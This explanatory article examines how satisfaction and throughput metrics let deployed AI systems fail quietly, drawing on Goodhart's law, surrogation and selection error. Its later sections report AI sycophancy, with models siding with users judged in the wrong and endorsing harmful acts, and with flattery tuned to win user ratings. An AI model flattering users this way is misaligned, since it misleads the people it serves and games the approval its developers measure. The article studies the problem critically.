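# How satisfaction and throughput metrics hide the failures of deployed AI systems

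## What satisfaction and throughput metrics record, and what a quiet failure is

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to answer customers, sort claims, draft documents and write code. They usually judge whether such a system is working by a few numbers, called key performance indicators (KPIs). Many are satisfaction metrics, such as survey scores, thumbs-up rates and return visits, which measure how much users like the system. Others are throughput metrics, such as calls handled, cases closed and code merged, which measure how much work the system processes and how fast.

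Neither kind of metric records whether the work achieved its purpose. That takes an outcome measure, which tracks whether the intended result occurred, such as whether a patient recovered or a problem stayed solved. Outcomes can take weeks to appear and cost money to measure, so organizations watch a proxy, a substitute that is cheaper or quicker to observe. A closed support case is a good proxy for a solved problem as long as closed cases reliably mean solved problems. Bill Schmarzo, who teaches AI-driven innovation at Iowa State University, complains in TechTarget's *Your AI isn't failing -- your metrics are* that data teams spend years checking whether such numbers are accurate and almost no time checking whether they are the right ones to measure. His article is an opinion piece and offers no data on how common the problem is.

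Evidence about outcomes has to come from the system in use, because testing the model before launch does not provide it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a deployed system's behavior depends on the model, the software around it (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and the setting in which people use it. They describe two clinical advice systems that run the same model. One sends a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give both systems the same score, although a patient could fare quite differently under each.

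### What makes a failure quiet

A value failure occurs when a system meets its performance targets but damages or fails to produce the good the organization deployed it for. A quiet failure is a value failure that triggers no alarm or complaint and causes no drop in the metrics the organization watches.

Suppose a bank deploys a bot to settle card disputes. The bot fails quietly if it closes disputes on schedule and the bank's metrics stay the same, but some customers give up on money the bank owes them. Other failures are easier to notice. If the server crashes, the bank has an outage, the count of contacts handled drops to zero, and engineers get an alert within minutes. If the bot tells a customer something absurd and the customer posts it online, the blunder is embarrassing but hard to miss. If the bot settles disputes well but costs more than the staff it replaced, the project is unprofitable,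 but the customers are still served well.

Whether a failure is quiet depends on what the organization looks at. The same abandoned disputes would be obvious at a bank that tracked how many customers got their money back.

### How the satisfaction numbers come about

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, calculates its satisfaction score in a common way. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, it asks users to take a survey at the end of a session and averages the ratings, out of 5, from the sessions in which they responded. A user who closes the window in frustration and ignores the survey doesn't affect the score.

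Few people leave a rating. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, looked at 8,880 support sessions from one month at a consumer-goods firm and found that customers had rated 537 of them, about 6%. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, examined 70,450 conversations from a fundraising platform, of which 3,911 (5.55%) had a rating. Of those ratings, 2,755 were 5s and only 355 were 3 or lower.

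A low response rate would matter less if the customers who responded resembled those who didn't. To check whether they did, Hong and Potteiger had a language model read every transcript and estimate the customer's satisfaction on the same five-point scale. The estimates averaged 3.62 for customers who had left a rating and 2.91 for those who had not. Hong and Potteiger both work for Dimension Labs, whose platform does this kind of transcript analysis. They concede that their test of the model was weak, because they could compare its estimates with actual ratings only for customers who left one, and most of those customers were content. They are confident that customers who left no rating were less satisfied, but less sure by how much.

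Software that classifies the tone of messages is a common supplement to surveys, but it can miss unhappy customers because they are often polite. In Potteiger's data, customers gave a low rating in only 29% of the conversations labeled negative. Some customers whose conversations were labeled neutral commented afterward that they had given up.

The thumbs-up rate comes from even fewer people. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. They think users lack motivation to click because it interrupts their work. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 clicks on the dislike button, 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. People repeat questions for various reasons,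 but 159 repeats for every dislike suggests that dissatisfied users usually don't click the button.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that users who click to give feedback tend to be very pleased or very annoyed. In their simulations, a plain average of the clicks missed the system's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. In practice, the average could make a system look worse than it is if angry users click more than contented ones, or better if disappointed users leave without clicking.

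Return rate doesn't depend on clicks. Nam and colleagues counted developers as returning if they used the assistant in one four-week period and sent it at least one request in the next. By that rule, a user who comes back because the first answer failed counts the same as one who comes back pleased. The tone of developers' messages in the first period correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether they returned.

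### How the throughput numbers come about

Handling time is the time staff spend on a contact or a customer. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports that average operator time per customer fell from 134 seconds to 93 when the technology company T-Tech replaced a scripted support bot with one built on a language model. This average can fall because staff work faster, or because fewer customers reach staff, including those who give up on the bot and so add no operator time.

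The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not anyone solved the problem. A count of cases closed by the bot expresses the same measure as a total. Both depend on a rule for deciding when a conversation is over, usually that the user has stopped replying.

Intercom, which sells a support bot called Fin, counts a "resolution" if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, the bot's last answer becomes an "assumed resolution". According to Intercom's help page, this includes a customer who is frustrated with the answer and just leaves, and the business pays $0.99 for it. Intercom takes the charge back if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, has waited 72 hours and added an automated check that the bot's reply was relevant. Microsoft's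 "resolved implied" category covers sessions that time out while the bot is not waiting for the user's input. Fin likewise does not count silence as a resolution if it has just asked the customer a question.

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a Fin customer posting as bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets by hand. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. The customer judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16, which leaves 7 in 40, or 17.5%. A sample of 16 tickets from one annoyed company can't establish a general error rate, but it does show that the check takes little work.

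The formula can change too. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes "verified" resolutions, where additional signals confirm a satisfactory outcome, from "contained" ones, where the bot handled the request without human involvement. Until May 18, 2026, only verified resolutions counted toward the automated resolution rate, but now both do. If 500 of a business's 1,000 conversations end in verified resolutions and 150 in contained ones, its rate rises from 50% to 65% with no change in the bot. Zendesk warned customers to expect a rise, recalculated up to two years of past data to match, and still bills only for verified resolutions. But a manager who compares the new dashboard with an old printout could mistake the 15-point rise for better performance.

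### What organizations decide with these numbers

For its launch, T-Tech first ran five bots side by side for nine days on 19,118 customers. It chose the in-house candidate with the highest containment rate, 84.4%, which also had the fewest critical errors in an expert review. That bot then went into an eight-day A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the metrics. The goal was to raise containment while keeping critical errors below 5% of expert-reviewed conversations. The limit on errors matters because, as Stoianov and colleagues state, closing a conversation does not necessarily resolve it.

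KPIs also affect whether a supplier keeps its contract. Under Britain's *Procurement Act 2023*, a public body that signs a contract worth more than £5 million must normally set and publish at least three KPIs. Section 71 requires it to assess the supplier against them at least once a year. Poor performance can now be a ground for excluding a supplier from later contracts, according to the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance key performance indicators* (2024). The UK Government's *Guidance* repeats the Act's definition of a KPI as a factor or measure against which a supplier's performance can be assessed during the contract. That definition covers containment rates as well as outcome measures.

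Companies can also base staffing decisions on these numbers. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (ITPro, *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*), and it had told the union that AI was lowering call volumes for human workers (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologized (Information Age, *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The bank said its assessment had not considered "all relevant business considerations", which leaves open whether the call figure was wrong. The failure did not stay quiet for long because the people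 answering the phones could see the queue.

Organizations still have good reasons to use these metrics. In T-Tech's A/B test, software counted closures across 35,297 conversations in eight days at almost no extra cost. The expert comparison of the two bots covered only 747 interactions and needed trained assessors, and an error was recorded only when at least three out of five agreed on its category. If the formula for a containment rate stays fixed, a manager can also use it to compare this week with last week, or one bot with another. But a containment rate doesn't measure outcomes. Organizations come to treat it as if it did through surrogation (mistaking the measure for the goal), and then weaken it by making it a target, as Goodhart's law predicts.

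### Two bots with the same dashboard

Two hypothetical support bots each receive 100,000 contacts a month, close 70,000 without a human, and pass the rest to staff. For both, 4% of users answer the satisfaction survey, and the average score is 4.5 out of 5. Bot A solves 95% of the cases it closes, while Bot B solves 75% and the users in the other 25% give up.

| Per month | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
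| Contacts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Closed without a human | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Survey score | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Closed and solved | 66,500 | 52,500 |
| Closed and unsolved | 3,500 | 17,500 |

The first three rows are the dashboard, and they match. The last row differs by 14,000 people a month.

The two bots' survey scores can match only if customers who gave up rarely answer. Suppose customers who got help rate the service 4.5 on average, those who gave up would rate it 2, and staff helped everyone passed to them. If both groups answered equally often, Bot A would score 4.4 and Bot B 4.1, a gap that might prompt questions. If those who gave up answered a quarter as often as the rest, the scores would be 4.5 and 4.4. If they never answered, both bots would score exactly 4.5.

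Counting how many customers with a closed case make contact again within a week would distinguish the two bots. If half of those who gave up tried again, and 5% of those whose problem was solved returned about something else, Bot A would see about 5,100 repeat contacts and Bot B about 11,400. Osmundsen (2026), an Intercom customer, requested this measure in May 2026 in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, and Intercom marked the feature as released in June.

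Repeat contact misses people who never come back, so to count them the organization has to check the cases themselves. If it picked 400 closed cases at random for each bot and checked whether the refund arrived or the account reopened, it should find about 380 solved under Bot A and 300 under Bot B. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than about 17 cases, so the difference between the bots would be clear.

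In T-Tech's A/B test of an old and a new bot, the satisfaction survey missed a difference in quality that expert review found. Experts found at least one error in 25.9% of the old bot's reviewed interactions and 9.3% of the new one's. Yet the average survey score was 4.45 for the old bot and 4.38 for the new, a gap that slightly favored the old bot and was not statistically significant. Repeat contact within 48 hours was consistent with the expert review, falling from 34.1% with the old bot to 28.9% with the new. That gap narrowed from 5.2 percentage points to 2.9 when the team counted repeat contacts over five days, so the choice of period matters. Containment rose along with quality, from 63.3% to 80.8%, so a high containment rate is not in itself evidence of failure.

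When a measure changes matters as well as what it measures. A lagging indicator shows a failure only after the harm has occurred. Return rate is one, because it falls only after dissatisfied users have left. A leading indicator changes early enough to allow action before most of the harm occurs. Repeat contact within 48 hours could be one for Bot B, if tests show that it predicts how many problems stay unsolved.

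## Why organizations come to treat the measure as the goal

The argument that ordinary metrics let AI systems fail quietly has four premises:

1. KPIs are proxies for the organization's purpose.
2. A proxy parts from the goal once an organization uses it to select or reward people or systems.
3. Organizations make their decisions by the proxy.
4. No outcome measure corrects those decisions in time.

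If all four premises hold for a deployed system, its metrics can improve while it gets worse at its job, and managers will keep or expand it. The argument depends on every premise, so an organization can protect itself by making any one of them false.

A KPI that measures the goal directly isn't a proxy. In *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, the accounting researchers Harris and Tayler (2019) give an example that comes close, ball bearings that must measure 10 millimeters across, give or take 0.0001. A production manager who focuses only on that standard will probably still make good bearings. If the company counted customer returns instead, the manager could persuade customers to log returns as rework, and recorded returns would fall with no gain in quality.

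A company could try to refute the premise that proxies diverge from goals under pressure by tying some support teams' pay to containment and leaving other teams' pay unchanged. If the same share of closed cases had been solved in both groups, the pressure would not have made containment a worse proxy.

Records of launches, staffing cuts and contract renewals would test whether organizations decide by the proxy. The premise that they do would fail if managers regularly set aside good KPIs because of evidence about outcomes. T-Tech partly did this when it capped critical errors in its A/B test. The premise has experimental support. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) describes a "quantification fixation" that biases decisions toward whatever comes with a number.

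The last premise is false wherever someone with the power to act gets outcome data early enough. Intel judged its processors mainly by clock speed in the late 1990s, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs*. When the company audited that metric, it found that extra speed increased heat and power consumption but improved computing performance less and less. It then gave weight to energy efficiency and overall capability as well.

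Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which is a version of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong as a universal rule, because some targets remain useful measures for years. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a simple case in which the law holds. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts awarding marks for asking questions. Students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning.

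Goodhart's law describes a result but not its cause. At least four mechanisms, with different remedies, can produce that result: gaming, surrogation, neglect of unmeasured work, and selection error.

### Gaming

People game a metric when they raise it in ways they know don't serve the goal. In *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956), V. F. Ridgway described a public employment agency that rated its interviewers by how many interviews they conducted, so they conducted as many as they could and spent too little time finding people jobs.

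In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), Steven Kerr described an insurer that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers who were underpaid complained, but those who were overpaid kept quiet, so new staff soon learned to pay when in doubt. The metric missed the overpayments that cost the insurer money.

The social scientist Donald Campbell generalized from such cases that the more an organization relies on a number for decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the process it measures. This is now called Campbell's law. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation* quotes his example of President Nixon's crackdown on crime. Campbell thought the crackdown's main effect was to corrupt the crime statistics, because police failed to record some crimes and downgraded others to less serious offenses.

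People can game a measure by falsifying records or by changing how they work while the records stay accurate. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* illustrates both with an IT help desk that rates technicians by tickets closed per shift. A technician may mark a ticket as closed when the problem remains (reporting distortion) or pick the easy tickets and leave the hard ones in the queue for weeks (operational distortion). An auditor can catch false entries by comparing the records with reality, but cherry-picking is harder to catch because every ticket marked as closed really is closed.

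A team that runs a support bot could raise its containment rate without solving any more cases, either by shortening the period of silence after which a case counts as resolved or by making the route to a human harder to find.

How much people cheat seems to depend on what they stand to gain. Chao and Larkin (2026) found in *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* that targets alone produced very little cheating. Cheating rose substantially when they increased the pay for each extra unit of performance or framed the goal as a comparison with other people. A containment target may therefore do little harm until a company attaches bonuses to it or ranks teams by it. But the findings may not apply to a technician who chooses easy tickets, because the study concerns cheating and the technician may not be breaking any rule.

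### Surrogation

People who game a metric know that it differs from the goal, but in surrogation people forget the difference. For example, a manager whose job is to please customers, and who tracks this with a survey, comes to think that the job is to raise the survey score.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named the phenomenon and tested it in two experiments. Participants acting as managers earned pay based on either one measure of a strategic goal or several measures of the same goal. Those paid on a single measure were more likely to act as though the measure were the goal. Some of this tendency remained when the researchers removed the incentive, and also when pursuing the measure cost participants money, so greed can't fully explain it.

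One proposed explanation is attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. Faced with a hard question, people often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. Three conditions make this likely: the goal is abstract, the measure is concrete and prominent, and the person doesn't consciously reject the switch. An organization trying to answer "Are we helping customers?" might easily answer "What is our containment rate?" instead.

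A year later, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers looked for a way to prevent surrogation by comparing managers who helped choose a strategy with managers who did not. Choosing the strategy reduced surrogation, but to the researchers' surprise, deliberating about it without making the choice did not. If the result carries over to AI deployments, letting a support team help decide the purpose of a new bot would reduce surrogation more than briefing the team on that purpose.

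Surrogation, or mistaking a measure for the goal it stands for, is hard to tell apart from ordinary self-interest. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to act as the manager of a water treatment plant and choose among nine ways to cut costs, each with some loss of water quality. Half received a fixed sum and half received 20% of the savings. On a nine-point scale where higher numbers counted as more surrogation, the fixed-pay group averaged 4.56 and the bonus group 6.98. But the bonus group earned more by choosing bigger savings, so they may have knowingly accepted worse water quality for the money.

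Strategic Finance describes a chess experiment, designed by Jeremiah Bentley, that separates the two. The material count, which adds up the pieces on the board, is a crude measure of who is winning. The engine score is better because it accounts for where the pieces stand. Bentley showed experienced players ten boards in each of three phases, along with the material count, and asked them to bet on the winner.

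The players bet for themselves in the first and third phases. In the second, they bet on behalf of a boss who divided a bonus among four players. The boss saw the material count and the bets but never the boards or the results. Some players knew the boss would also read their written reasons, while others knew the boss would not.

Bentley measured bias by comparing bets on pairs of boards like these:

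| | Engine score | Material count |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in pieces | 4.34 | 4 |
| Advantage in position | 4.36 | 0 |

The two positions are almost equally good, so a skilled player should bet about the same on each. Players who couldn't explain their bets to the boss began to bet much more on boards with an advantage in pieces. They may have been trying to impress the boss, who could see only that advantage, but they kept doing it in the third phase, when there was no boss and the bias cost them money. Players whose explanations reached the boss did not show the bias with the boss or in the third phase.

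The lasting bias is good evidence that having to perform for a measure can lead people to believe in it. But it comes from players betting on chess positions, so we don't know how long the belief would last in a company. Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2022), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, found that more brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as the goal. This fits the idea that people can resist surrogation with effort.

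### Wells Fargo and cross-selling

The best-known business example of surrogation, though disputed, is the American bank Wells Fargo, where employees opened 3.5 million deposit and card accounts without customers' consent. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked its progress by cross-selling, the number of products each customer held. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, set the target with the slogan "Eight is great".

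Harris and Tayler argue that cross-selling at Wells Fargo was a metric, not a strategy, and that it displaced the bank's real strategy. This damaged the customer relationships the metric was supposed to track. In the first quarter of 2017, after the scandal broke, credit card applications were down 42% from a year earlier and new checking accounts were down 35%. The bank paid $185 million in initial fines, and in 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing until it improved its governance.

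The bank's own statements complicate that account. The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Could the Wells Fargo debacle have been predicted?* quotes the bank's annual report for 2005, which described its "primary strategy" as satisfying customers' financial needs and earning all of their business through cross-selling. The journalist Ken Otterbourg noted that Stumpf and other executives talked about cross-selling constantly in earnings calls until the spring of 2015. Surrogation may have set in among executives long before the scandal, or cross-selling may really have been the strategy, as the bank said.

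The false accounts themselves look more like gaming. An employee who opens an account without the customer's knowledge can hardly believe that it builds a relationship. Richard Cordray, a former head of the federal consumer finance regulator, blamed the bank's bonus scheme, but employees under investigation cited pressure to meet quotas more often than bonuses. An internal investigation found that managers called products that customers did not need "slippage" and accepted some of it as a normal part of doing business.

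Harris and Tayler answer that none of these pressures could have existed if the bank had not counted accounts. That makes counting necessary for the fraud, but not the root cause they claim it is, because many companies count sales without forging them.

### Neglect of unmeasured work

Even honest employees who remember the goal will tend to neglect work that earns them nothing. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built the standard model of this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the model's simplest form, a worker divides time between two tasks that both matter to the employer, but the employer can measure only one of them. A bonus on the measured task makes the worker try harder, but it also draws time away from the other task.

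Suppose a support worker closes new cases and also checks whether earlier fixes have held. The daily value of each task is $100 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours add the most value. On a flat wage, the worker is willing to work eight hours and doesn't mind how they are split, so the employer asks for four on each task. If the employer then adds a bonus for closed cases, the worker works a ninth hour and spends all nine closing cases, because checking pays nothing extra.

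| Per day | Flat wage | Bonus for closed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hours closing cases | 4 | 9 |
| Hours checking fixes | 4 | 0 |
| Value of closing cases | $200 | $300 |
| Value of checking fixes | $200 | $0 |
| Total value | $400 | $300 |

If the number of closed cases rises in line with their value, the KPI rises by 50% while the total value falls by 25%, not counting the bonus the employer pays. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be the better contract even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well. The employer could also find a way to measure the second task, or give the two tasks to different people.

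Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka tested the model's prediction in Chinese factories. According to Klein's (2013) summary in *Field Experiment in Multitasking*, employees judged by objective criteria favor tasks with measurable output at the expense of equally important tasks that are harder to measure.

Satisfaction metrics may redirect effort in the same way. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) examines whether customer surveys lead employees to prioritize visible friendliness over technical quality, which customers find harder to judge. The same question applies to chatbots, because users notice a warm tone at once but may never learn that a confident answer was wrong.

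The flat-wage remedy is hard to apply to software. It relies on people who will do some unrewarded work as long as nothing pulls them away from it. If developers tune a bot only to close cases, they have no reason to expect it to check whether its fixes lasted. They would have to build that check into the bot's training or its tests.

### Selection error

A metric can mislead an organization that simply chooses whichever version of a product scores best, even if nobody games the metric, confuses it with the goal or neglects other work.

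Let a version's score *m* be the sum of its true value *v* and some noise *n*. Count all three from the average version, so that zero means average, and suppose that value and noise are independent and normally distributed. Then the expected value of a version with score *m* is

E[*v* | *m*] = *m* × var(*v*) / (var(*v*) + var(*n*))

where var stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies from version to version. A high score can come from high value or from favorable noise. The fraction in the formula is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value, and only that share of a lead is likely to be real. If value and noise vary equally, the fraction is 0.5. A winning version that leads by 2 is then better by 1 on average.

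The overstatement grows as the team compares more versions. If both variances equal 1, the best of ten versions will score about 2.2 on average and be worth about 1.1, while the best of a hundred will score about 3.5 and be worth about 1.8. The second winner is the better product, but it will disappoint the team more because it falls further short of its score. With noise of this kind, picking the top scorer is still the right decision, and the only mistake is to believe its score. Manheim makes a related point about basketball, where height correlates with skill but the few best players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest.

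A bigger test reduces noise that comes purely from chance. If T-Tech divided its customers evenly among the five bots it first compared, each bot served about 3,800, and chance would typically have moved a containment rate near 84% by only about 0.6 percentage points. But adding customers would not make the containment rate a better measure of whether the bot solved their problems, because a conversation can end without a solution.

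The problem is worse when the "noise" is something users like, such as flattery. They will reward it every time a company repeats the test, so a larger sample only confirms the flattering version's lead. Flattery can also reduce value directly, for example when a bot agrees with a mistake it should have corrected. If a flattering version gains 3 points in user ratings for its charm and loses 1 for its errors, it wins by 2 points even though it is the worse product.

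The formula then needs another term, the covariance of value and noise, which is negative when versions with more of one tend to have less of the other:

E[*v* | *m*] = *m* × (var(*v*) + cov(*v*, *n*)) / (var(*v*) + var(*n*) + 2cov(*v*, *n*))

Suppose value has a variance of 1, flattery has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The fraction is then −0.5 divided by 2, or −0.25. A version that scores 2 points higher therefore provides 0.5 less value on average, and the team would do better to launch the lower-scoring one. These figures are invented, but they show that when pleasing users conflicts strongly enough with helping them, a higher score can indicate a worse version.

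Developers who train a model on user approval repeat this selection many times over. Machine learning researchers who optimize a proxy see performance on the true objective improve at first, then level off and finally get much worse, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A plausible reason is that real improvements are the easiest way to raise the proxy early on, and after they run out, the only changes left are those that raise the score without helping. Flattery can be one of these, as OpenAI learned from an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Researchers can stop training near the peak only if they measure performance separately from the proxy during training.

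### Metric fixation and the defense of metrics

The historian Jerry Muller gave the broadest critique in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He objects mainly to metric fixation, the reliance on numerical targets instead of judgment based on experience, even where the numbers capture the goal poorly. He also objects to measuring too much and measuring the wrong things, though not to measurement itself. Tying pay to the measures makes the damage worse.

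The Inexact Sciences quotes several of Muller's examples from policing. In 2014 a whistleblower told a British parliamentary committee that London police had downgraded robberies to "theft snatch" to meet targets. Muller also describes commanders who valued every drug arrest equally. The arrests that produced the best figures did little to reduce the sale of drugs.

Michael Schrage of MIT replied to Muller, and to Harris and Tayler, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*. He thinks organizations suffer because they don't take measurement seriously enough. He argues that Wells Fargo's leaders were at fault because they turned a harmless count into a target and attached rewards and punishments to it. He thinks managers should find a better metric if the current one fits the strategy badly.

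Schrage's example of a good metric comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Its main KPI at first was the number of jobs it created, with a goal of one million in a year. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told the managers he would penalize them if revenue went above a certain level, because that would mean they were taking too much money from the site. Schrage draws his cases largely from companies that became famous successes, so we can't tell from them how many others took metrics just as seriously and failed.

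Schrage also questions Muller's faith in judgment. He cites decades of research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple statistical rules usually predicted events better than experts did. This is a serious objection to replacing a dashboard with a manager's instinct. But researchers could compare the accuracy of the rules and the experts only because they knew what had actually happened. The findings therefore support relying on a metric such as containment rate only if someone has checked it against outcomes.

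There is evidence that ordinary companies can handle metrics with care. Van der Stede, Vargus and colleagues (2006), in *Performance Measure Properties*, studied how car dealerships reward their managers. The dealerships gave the most weight to measures that were harder to distort or manipulate. They used several bonuses to balance different parts of the job. To deter manipulation, they also used rewards that depend on later judgment, such as promotion.

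The hospital group Intermountain Healthcare took similar care over back pain, which usually goes away on its own within weeks. Harris and Tayler report that the group tracked whether doctors waited four weeks before recommending scans or other more invasive steps. It set the target at 80% because some patients need immediate treatment, and it paid no bonus for meeting the target. Tayler had advised Intermountain, and the article relies on the staff's favorable opinions rather than data on patient outcomes.

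The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Tayler told the business writer Bennett Voyles, in *Making your numbers*, that he is "a big believer in the use of metrics". They disagree about whether the trouble comes from measurement itself or from managing it badly, and the answer depends on how the measure comes to replace the goal.

Gaming fits Schrage's diagnosis well. Chao and Larkin found that people cheated little to meet a target when it wasn't tied to extra pay or social comparison, so a company can reduce gaming by changing its rewards while keeping its metrics.

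Surrogation is harder for him to explain away. The bias in Bentley's experiment outlasted the bonus, and Harris and Tayler say that the presence of a metric is enough to cause some surrogation. Good leaders are presumably prone to it too. Paying people on several measures and letting them explain their results in writing both worked in experiments, but these remedies are still ways of measuring better. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), a more flexible measurement system also helped, at least in a fast-changing business environment and when investment decisions had opportunity costs.

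When workers neglect a task because it isn't measured, an employer can weaken the bonus, as Muller would prefer, or measure the task, as Schrage would. Measuring it is better if the measure is good, but a poor measure would give workers another proxy to pursue.

Selection error matters most for AI systems, and neither diagnosis quite covers it. A team that launches the version that scores highest in an A/B test may have no bonus at stake and be clear about its goal, so better incentives wouldn't help. Intuition about which version is better might not help either. The team has to find out, for at least a sample of cases, whether users got what they needed, and then check whether the metric matches those findings. This adds measurement, as Schrage wants, but much of it may depend on the kind of experienced judgment that Muller defends, as T-Tech's expert review did.

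## When users approve of answers that do not serve them

If every user of an AI system left an honest rating, the average would be good evidence about anything users can judge when they rate, such as whether the system was polite, whether its answer was easy to follow and whether they would use it again. But users often can't tell then whether the answer was right or did them any good, and sometimes they never can.

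### What users can judge, and when

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) summarizes the scheme that Phillip Nelson proposed in 1970. Buyers already know what they are getting with an ordinary good such as petrol, have to inspect a search good such as clothes before buying it, and discover the quality of an experience good such as wine by consuming it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers can't judge even after use.

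Car repair is a credence good. If a mechanic replaces brake shoes that had plenty of wear left, the owner can tell that the new ones work but not that the repair was unnecessary. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* pairs this example with its opposite. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something. In both cases the customer knows the result but not what would have happened with a different expert.

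Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modeled a competitive market in which customers lack the expertise to assess a service before or after they buy it, and showed that fraud never disappears from it. Developers of AI systems can end up supplying worse answers without intending to cheat if they keep whichever version users rate highest, because users can't mark a system down for faults they can't detect.

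Most uses of AI combine things the user can judge with things the user can't:

| Use | What the user can judge | What usually stays unknown to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of a reply | Whether it was friendly, at once | Very little |
| Recipe | Whether the dish turned out well, after cooking | Very little |
| Legal advice | Whether it was clear and reassuring | Whether better advice would have won the case |
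| Tutoring | Whether the explanation seemed clear and, later, the exam mark | What the mark would have been with other help |
| Emotional support | Whether talking brought relief | Whether different advice would have saved the friendship |

The timing of a rating request matters most for experience goods, which people can judge only after using them. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a recipe before cooking it is only reporting that it looks plausible. If the company asked the next day, after the user had cooked it, the rating would be good evidence about the recipe. But asking later wouldn't help with a contract clause that nobody ever disputes, because the client never finds out whether it would have held up in court. The company would need a lawyer to review a sample of the advice.

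Tutoring and emotional support are harder to classify. Their effects show up eventually, but users have nothing to compare them with and usually rate the service long before the effects appear.

### Flattery in advice about quarrels

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Users can't easily spot it because people sometimes deserve agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people.

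The researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In another set, users described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Of the replies that clearly took a position, 47% endorsed the act.

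The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other experiment, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. The table shows how far the flattering replies moved participants' answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical ones.

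| Effect of flattery, in points | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

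Flattered participants were less willing to apologize or change their behavior, but they rated the replies higher and were more inclined to come back. Among participants who wrote a message to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor the stated source of a reply significantly changed how far flattery swayed people. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI rated it lower than those who believed a person had written it, but flattery influenced both groups about equally. A low rating therefore didn't mean that the participant had resisted the advice.

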